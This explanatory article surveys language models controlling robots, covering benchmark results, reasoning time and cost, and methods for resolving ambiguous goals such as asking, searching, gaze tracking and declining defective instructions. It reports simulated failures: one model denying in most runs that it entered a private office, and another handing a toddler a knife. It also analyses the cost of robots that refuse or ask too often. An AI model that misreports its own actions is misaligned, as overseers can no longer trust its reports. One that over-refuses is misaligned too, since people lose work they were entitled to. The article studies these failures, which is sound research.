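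Removing parts of the harness also caused failures partway through a task. The complete system succeeded in all four layouts of a task to put a block in a box. Without a record of its earlier actions, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement. Four layouts are very few, but the failure makes sense because the model had no record of having already tried that placement.

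Robots' Last Exam tests models on whole jobs, such as making milk tea, making coffee or scanning goods at a till. The order specifies what to deliver, and the model has to choose the materials, equipment and sequence. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports results for nine models on 16 of these workflows, all in simulation.

The test has two versions. In the first, the model controls two free-floating grippers and a movable camera. Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 workflows, Opus 5.5 completed two, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. In the second, the grippers belong to a simulated Astribot S1, a mobile robot with two arms, and the model has to stay within the robot's joint limits. No model completed any workflow in 144 runs.

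The jobs were the same in both versions, so the fall to zero shows that a realistic body adds a great deal of difficulty. But Fable 5.2 still failed 11 workflows without one, so joint limits can't explain all the failures. Each model tried each workflow only once, so Fable's lead over Opus could easily be chance.

The developers also tested 80 separate subtasks, each of which starts from a correct intermediate state. Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of these, compared with 12.5% of the full workflows. 新浪科技 puts the difference down to small errors that carry over, such as loosely packed coffee grounds that spoil the next step. That surely happens, but the numbers alone don't require it. If each workflow has five subtasks and each succeeds independently 48.75% of the time, all five will succeed in

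0.4875⁵ ≈ 0.028

or about 3% of runs. Opus did better than that, perhaps because some workflows are easier than others throughout.

Fable 5.2 used about 38% of its requests to write code or handle files, for example to process an image so that the model could see it more clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra, Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote no code and used 83% to 87% of their requests for movement commands. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the finding that Opus 5.5 performed far better with AMP1, which relies on code, than with Astranomy.

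### When the model misreads the scene

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, provides the strongest evidence that problems with movement don't explain every failure. It tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely.

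In one situation, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The fault lies somewhere between the images and the choice of action. Movement can't have failed, because the robot delivered the knife, and the model's behavior in writing makes it unlikely that it treats knives as suitable for toddlers. Success on an implicit-goal task also depends on this stage between image and action. For example, a robot that sorts goods by price can apply the right rule correctly and still build the wrong row if it misreads what it sees.

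Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. A robot's own report may therefore not be a reliable way to find out whether a job went as intended.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rates are not estimates of what would happen in a home. Haiku is also a small model, and in AMP1 its performance dropped far more than Opus 5.5's when it had only plain images. A stronger model with depth measurements might misread fewer scenes. But the comparison with the written versions is informative at any failure rate. A model's answer to a written description of a kitchen shows what it would do if it had understood the kitchen correctly, but not whether it can reach that understanding from images.

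AMP1 also had some failures unrelated to movement. On LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with objects moved or different objects requested, it succeeded in 95.2% of trials, compared with 34.9% for π0.5. Its weakest results were in the Goal suite, where it succeeded in 81.4% of trials when objects had changed places and 91.4% when the request had changed. In almost all failed trials in that suite, AMP1 stopped because it judged the task complete. Human reviewers found its interpretation reasonable, but it differed from the checking program's rule. Better motor control would not have prevented these disagreements about the goal.

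The view that models infer goals well therefore holds best for strong models given clear images and a stated rule. It explains the cubes that missed the plate and the empty washing machine, but not the knife. Most of these experiments can't properly test this view because their instructions leave little to infer.

### Waiting for the model to think

Most published success rates don't account for the time the model spends reasoning. RoboLab and RoboDojo pause the simulation while the model reasons, and the five-minute limit in the hardware trials counted only the time spent moving. On the real arm, AMP1's successful trials took an average of 280 seconds, including 211 seconds of reasoning. For the cube and the banana, AMP1 took 182 seconds, seven times as long as the 26 seconds π0.5 took.

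More complicated set-ups take even longer. In the RoboColiseum experiments, the complete system took an average of 32.5 minutes on the instruction-following tasks. Without feedback on how far each movement had strayed from the command, it took an average of 58.3 minutes, and its success rate fell from 90% to 80%.

In Robots' Last Exam, Fable 5.2 took about five hours per workflow. By comparison, a barista makes a latte in a few minutes. The model read about 54 million tokens (the word fragments by which developers measure and charge for text) and wrote about 850,000. The input for one workflow costs about $54 for every dollar that a provider charges per million input tokens, before any discount for repeated text.

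Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, projects in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that within a year the best system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, with each taking minutes and costing about $12. This assumes that the pace since September continues, and three months is a short period from which to predict a year. But language models already rank first and second on the company's index, ahead of every design built specifically for robots.

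### Why specialised policies may keep an advantage

Speed is the simplest argument for specialised policies. A robot that does the same job all day gains nothing from working out the goal again each time, and its owner pays for every minute of reasoning. When objects move, speed also affects whether the job succeeds. AMP1 can't reconsider a path until the arm has finished it, so it may respond too late to a slipping jar or an item on a conveyor. Bagherieh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that in most of their evaluations, nothing moves unless the robot moves it.

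Another argument is that some skills are hard to put into words or code. Paimon's lead in RoboColiseum came on tasks such as opening doors and pouring, where the hand has to keep adjusting to what it touches. Folding a shirt into a washing machine is probably similar. A policy trained on demonstrations can learn these adjustments without anyone describing them, while AMP1's model has to write them as waypoints.

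Bagherieh and colleagues reply that a policy that fails half its tasks is not practical, however fast it is. On RoboLab-120, the strongest VLA on the leaderboard succeeded in 49.2% of trials and the strongest WAM in 42.9%. The researchers expect the general-purpose approach to become practical as models get cheaper, citing estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year. Lower prices don't by themselves make the robot faster. Practice may help with speed, since the model needed about half as many calls per trial on RoboDojo once it had saved useful code from earlier attempts.

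The saved notes and code also helped cheaper models. Haiku 5.5 scored 19.8% on RoboDojo after its own practice and 42.7% when given the notes and code from Opus 5.5. The same change raised Sonnet 5.5's score from 47.2% to 69.5%. An expensive model could therefore solve a task once, and a cheaper model could use its notes and code to repeat the task.

A compromise is to have a general-purpose model choose what the robot does and a specialised policy control its movements. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes such a system, tested on RoboMME, a set of manipulation tasks that require memory. GPT-6 Astra uses a stored history of images to choose each subgoal, π0.5 carries it out, and a small VLM checks whether it is complete. The system calls GPT-6 Astra again only when the VLM judges the subgoal complete or when a task-specific event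 occurs.

The system succeeded in 79.13% of trials, 34.62 percentage points above the best earlier result that didn't rely on privileged information. It averaged 3.63 calls to GPT-6 Astra and about 81 seconds per trial. AMP1 with Opus 5.5 made 34.8 calls per trial on RoboLab-120, though the tasks are different. A few calls might be enough for the price row, with one to read the labels and determine the order and the rest to choose each item in turn.

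Bagherieh and colleagues also suggest using recordings of AMP1 at work to train faster policies. Specialised policies would then still run on the robot, while general-purpose models would produce some of the demonstrations that people now record by remote control.

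## What to do when the scene does not settle the goal

If a robot is told to find the cup that matches the saucer and two cups have the same blue rim, the goal is ambiguous, and a stronger model won't help. The robot can guess, ask, search for more evidence or decline, and each choice has a drawback.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the robot gives the likeliest goal a probability *p*, a wrong action costs *L* and a question costs *c*. If the person's answer always settles the matter, the robot should ask when

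(1 − p) · L > c

The left side is the expected loss from acting on the most likely goal. If a wrong action has a loss of 10 and a question has a loss of 1, then at 70% confidence the expected loss from acting is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the robot should ask. At 95% it is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the robot should act. The two sides are equal at 90%, so if nine in ten people would build the price row from left to right, asking about the direction and just starting have the same expected loss.

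How confident the robot should be before it acts without asking depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the person can easily swap the cups, a mistake might be only twice as bad as asking a question, and the robot should act even at 70% confidence. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as asking, the robot should ask whenever its confidence is below 99.9%.

Answers can also be unclear. If the robot would still choose wrongly 5% of the time after asking, the expected penalty for asking is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the robot should ask only when its confidence is below 85%. But an answer may be useful more than once. A robot that learns that someone counts plastic wine glasses as breakable doesn't have to ask that person again.

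The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. But when someone asks a robot to throw out the junk mail, discarding a real letter is much worse than keeping a leaflet. In such cases the robot should compare the expected loss of each possible action, and the best action may not be the one that fits the most likely goal.

### Why confidence has to be calibrated

The rule works only if the robot's confidence is *calibrated*, which means that when it reports 95% confidence in a goal, it is right about 95% of the time. A robot that reports 95% but is right only 70% of the time will act, with an expected loss of 3, when asking would have meant a loss of 1. A robot that reports 70% but is right 95% of the time will ask, with a loss of 1, when acting would have meant an expected loss of 0.5. In this example, overconfidence adds 2 to the expected loss per request, and underconfidence adds 0.5. Misread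 scenes, like those in which a simulated robot brought a toddler a knife, are dangerous partly because the robot may be confident enough to act without asking.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method for this problem. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns unreliable scores into a set of options with a known error rate. A language model scores several possible next steps for the robot. Beforehand, the developers run the model on example tasks and record the score it gives the correct step in each.

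Suppose there are 99 examples and the robot's owner accepts errors in 10% of tasks. The technique takes the 90th highest of the 99 scores as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.2, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2 in a new task. If three cups score 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03, it keeps the first two and asks the person to choose. If they score 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, it keeps only the first and acts.

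The correct option will be in the set at least 90% of the time on average, as long as new tasks come from the same mix as the examples. This is true even if a score of 0.75 doesn't mean a 75% chance of being right. Uninformative scores lead to larger sets and more questions, not more errors. In simulation and on real robots, KnowNo reached the completion rates users had chosen, with 10% to 24% less human help than methods without such a guarantee.

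KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover errors in vision or movement, and it holds only if the person gives the right help when asked. It is also an average, so a robot could meet a 90% target while doing much worse on a rare but dangerous kind of request. KnowNo controls the error rate but doesn't weigh how bad a particular mistake would be against the burden of asking a question.

IntroPlan, a later method from 2024, also tries to match a robot's uncertainty to the real ambiguity of the task. Other researchers have looked for evidence that could settle the goal without a clarifying question.

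### Searching the scene

When the missing evidence is behind a door or too far away to recognise, the robot can go and look. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE, a system for requests such as "I want to crack walnuts". GPT-5 infers what kind of tool the person needs, an object detector proposes candidates, and GPT-5 chooses among them. AIDE then compares new camera images with stored examples of suitable tools about ten times a second. It calls GPT-5 again only if it can't find a suitable tool.

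If no candidate matches the examples well enough, the robot explores. If it sees something similar in the distance, it approaches the area with the most promising candidates. Otherwise, it infers where the tool might be hidden and goes there, for example to the fridge for a cold drink.

Xu and colleagues tested AIDE's planning on 400 instruction-picture pairs, half using generated pictures and half real photographs. AIDE planned correctly for 83% of the pairs with generated pictures and 88% of those with photographs. The next best system reached 49% and 54%, and GPT-5 alone reached 29.5% and 33.5%. The gap was much smaller for tool choice alone, where IntroPlan scored 82.0% and 87.5% and AIDE scored 94.5% and 95.0%.

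The difference was greatest when the detector couldn't find the tool at all. AIDE planned correctly in 64% and 65% of these cases, while no other system exceeded 12%. These scores measure whether the robot would look in a sensible place, not whether it would find the tool. On a real robot, AIDE located the right object for all six requests, including a Coke in a fridge and tape in a drawer. Six is too few to estimate a success rate.

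AIDE decides when to explore using similarity thresholds set by experiment, so it lacks KnowNo's guarantee. When its fast matching chose wrongly, AIDE detected the problem in only 63.5% of cases with generated pictures and 57.1% with photographs. In the rest, nothing would have prompted it to search further or ask for help.

Searching also can't reveal a preference. A robot can find both tea and cola for a thirsty person and still not know which one they want.

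### Watching the person

A person's recent actions can show what they want next. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022) is an early test of this kind of inference, with 10,000 episodes, all in text. In one example, a person takes fruit from the fridge, puts it on the counter and asks, "can you hand me that one on the table please?" The table holds a knife, a dry rag and a cooked burger. The person needs the knife to slice the fruit.

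A typical scene has more than 200 movable objects. A program writes the requests by modelling a speaker who balances clarity against effort, so they are often vague in the way human speech is. The robot has to combine the words with the person's earlier actions. Every policy that Wan and colleagues trained succeeded in less than 20% of the test episodes, even though the text format meant it did not have to recognise anything in an image.

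*WatchAct* contains 3,000 tasks, each of which gives a model an instruction and a real video of a person at a table. The videos average 24 seconds. The model writes a plan, and a program checks whether the plan would produce the right arrangement. In 455 tasks, the person gestures or refers to an object ambiguously instead of stating the intent.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, planned correctly in 32.4% of these 455 tasks. It resolved 43.1% of the ambiguous references but only 18.0% of the gestures and similar cues. Human annotators scored 95.0%, so the videos nearly always contain enough evidence to settle the goal. Part of the gap may be because the models received only one frame per second and could miss a quick gesture. Newer models may do better.

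Instructions that used the person's own left and right were harder still. GPT-5.4 scored 19.5 points lower on them in one camera view, and 11.0 points lower in another, than on instructions that used the camera's left and right. A robot that builds a price row for someone across the table has the same difficulty.

Gemini planned 36.8% of all 3,000 tasks correctly, and π0.5 completed 21.5% of tasks when it received correct plans. If planning and execution failures were independent, the two models together would complete about 8% of tasks. They completed 16.3%, probably because short tasks are easier both to plan and to carry out.

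### Following the person's gaze

People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so their gaze can identify the target when their words don't. In *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a person wears glasses that track where they are looking. When the person says a keyword, the system takes the image from the glasses' camera and outlines the object the person is looking at. It then finds the object that looks most similar in the robot's own view.

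The policy, based on GR00T N1.5, receives this information in two ways. The system draws the outline on the robot's camera image and also sends the object's position and appearance directly to the part of the policy that produces movements. The instruction can then be as general as "pick up the outlined object". In a comparison of designs on two tasks involving bread and a bowl, the policy succeeded in 34 of 60 trials with the outline alone and in 55 with both signals.

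Gaze2Act succeeded in 83.5% of trials on a real humanoid robot, across 15 tasks with 50 trials each. The best alternative, which found the target from a detailed verbal description, succeeded in 41.5%. On the ten tasks that involved choosing whole objects, Gaze2Act chose correctly in 93.0% of trials and the alternative in 68.0%. On five tasks where gaze indicated which part of an object to grasp, such as the handle or head of a hammer, Gaze2Act succeeded in 72.4% of trials.

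Gaze2Act did less well when the person changed their mind after the robot had started to move. It succeeded in 14 of 30 such trials, against five for the best alternative.

The method finds the target by its appearance, so it might confuse two cups that look alike. A careful description could distinguish all the targets in the experiment. Zuo and colleagues also point out that people's eyes wander, and that sudden head movements or hidden objects can disrupt the matching. Someone comparing four prices will look at all four goods, and a robot can't tell from their gaze which end of the row should be the cheap one.

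### Keeping track of goals in a conversation

People sometimes work out their goal only as they talk. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may decide on a vanilla cake for 12 and later mention that it can't contain dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called GOOD, which keeps a list of possible goals in plain language. After each exchange, a language model adds new candidates and removes unlikely ones.

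In one version of GOOD, the model compares the candidates in pairs and judges which is likelier given the conversation. A clear win adds two points to a candidate's wins, and a clear loss adds two to its losses. With α as the points for wins plus one and β as the points for losses plus one, the candidate's score is

α / (α + β)

The system acts on candidates that score at least 0.85 and whose scores are not too uncertain. A candidate with three clear wins and no losses scores 7/8 = 0.875, which meets the 0.85 threshold. With only two clear wins and no losses, it scores 5/6 ≈ 0.83, which is too low, so the system may choose to talk about that goal further.

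This score is the share of comparisons a candidate wins, not the probability that it is the person's goal. Two incompatible goals can both exceed 0.85 if the other candidates are poor. The score would therefore need calibration before a robot could use it in the rule for asking.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the list always included the right answer, comparing candidates in pairs identified it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely answer or for probabilities succeeded in 56% to 63% of cases. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, comparing pairs found the right answer in only 33.3% of cases, no better than simpler methods, so the difficulty was in generating the right goal rather than recognising it.

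In conversations about groceries, household chores and programming, at least one of GOOD's seven configurations matched or beat systems that kept only the conversation or a summary of it. This is modest evidence, because having seven configurations gave GOOD more chances to do well. Language models also simulated the users and graded most of the results, and the household robot worked entirely through text.

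### Detecting what the person left out

A robot can ask about a missing goal only if it suspects one is missing. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested this with 500 text-based planning problems. They removed one to five goals from the robot's version of each problem and gave a language model the plan the person expected the robot to follow. If that plan includes stacking a block that none of the stated goals mentions, for example, the person may have another goal.

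The researchers first asked the models to name all the person's goals. In a second experiment, each model wrote questions, another language model answered them playing the person, and the first model tried again to name the goals. The table shows the percentage of cases in which two mid-sized open models identified the missing goals exactly.

| Type of problem | Gemma 4, no questions | Gemma 4, with answers | Qwen3.5, no questions | Qwen3.5, with answers |
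|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18 | 55 | 27 | 35 |
| Making sandwiches | 24 | 32 | 25 | 22 |
| Delivering packages | 32 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| Operating rovers | 29 | 39 | 56 | 52 |
| Operating satellites | 8 | 9 | 15 | 16 |

Asking questions helped Gemma a great deal with blocks and somewhat with most other problems, but it helped Qwen little except with blocks. One reason is that the simulated person sometimes gave wrong or confusing answers. The successes may also overstate how well the models reason, because the answers often listed the missing goals outright.

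With the answers, both models also added unwanted goals more often. The share of responses containing them rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. An extra goal can be worse than a missing one, because a person can ask again for something the robot left undone but may not be able to recover something it threw away.

None of the models in the first experiment asked a question unprompted, but the prompt told them to name the goals, so this is weak evidence about how they would behave in a kitchen. The experiment also included no frontier models, so it doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would notice an omission.

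### Learning to decline

Other instructions are defective, such as "push the orange block" when the blocks are red, blue and pink. *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMA, a benchmark with more than 14,000 defective instructions, 159 of them for testing. Some ask for a colour, shape or object that isn't there, or for a movement the arm can't make. Others are dangerous or nonsensical. A program produced many of the instructions by replacing a word in a valid CALVIN instruction.

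The RationalVLA policy joins a VLM to a separate network that produces the movements. The VLM learns to end its reply with one of two special markers. The marker for acting carries task information to the movement network, while the marker for rejecting sends a signal of all zeros, which stops the arm. Defective instructions made up 30% of the training data.

Each test begins with a defective instruction, followed by a chain of five valid CALVIN commands in unfamiliar wording. The table compares the average number of valid commands completed in these tests and in tests without a defective instruction.

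| System | Familiar wording | New wording | New wording after a defective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement policy alone | 3.35 | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o as a filter for that policy | 3.35 | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 3.53 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

Song and colleagues emphasise RationalVLA's lead in the last column, where it completed 0.96 more commands than the version with GPT-4o. But its lead was slightly larger, at 1.06, without any defective instructions, so the advantage seems to come from understanding new wording, not from declining defective instructions more accurately. GPT-4o also protected the movement policy well, since that pair completed only 0.12 fewer commands when given a defective instruction.

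Trials on a real arm fit this explanation. RationalVLA succeeded in 85.0% of trials with unusual wording and 80.0% of trials where a defective instruction came first. The policy with GPT-4o succeeded in 16.7% and 8.3%, so it failed at most of the valid tasks even without a defective instruction.

Learning to decline did not visibly hurt performance on valid commands, where RationalVLA did slightly better than the movement policy even with familiar wording. This comparison can't rule out harm, though, because RationalVLA also has a VLM that the policy lacks, and its benefit could hide some wrong refusals. A fairer comparison would use two copies of RationalVLA, only one of them trained on defective instructions. It is also unclear whether the version tested on valid commands had been trained to decline at all, since the description of that test mentions only CALVIN's training data.

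Asking is often more helpful than declining. Someone who says "orange" may mean the red block, and a short question would settle it. If the object is out of reach, the robot could ask the person to move it closer. RationalVLA's training replies contain only an apology.

### Asking or declining too often

A robot that asks about every request rarely makes a mistake, but it isn't very useful. Suppose it receives 100 requests, of which 80 are clear, ten have two equally likely goals and ten are defective. As before, the penalty is 10 for a wrong action and 1 for a question. The penalty for a wrong refusal is 5, and there is none for declining a defective request. Assume the robot handles every clear request correctly if it acts.

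- A robot that always acts makes about five mistakes on the ambiguous requests and ten on the defective ones, at a cost of 150.
- A robot that always asks pays 100.
- A robot that declines everything wrongly refuses 90 requests, at a cost of 450.
- A robot that asks only about the ambiguous requests and declines only the defective ones pays 10.

A robot could get a perfect score on a test of only defective instructions by declining everything, or on a test of only clear instructions by always acting.

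RAMA includes both defective and valid instructions, but its score doesn't separate attempting a defective instruction from declining a valid one. Defective instructions don't count towards the success rate, so attempting one doesn't lower a robot's score unless it disrupts the commands that follow. Declining a valid command presumably counts as a failure, but the published results don't distinguish it from other failures, such as dropping a block.

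The KnowNo evaluation reports how many tasks the robot completes and how much human help it needs. A robot that asked every time would do well on the first measure and badly on the second, so the evaluation can detect unnecessary questions. It does not measure unnecessary refusals. A test could measure both by mixing clear, ambiguous and defective requests and reporting how often the robot acts, asks and declines for each kind.
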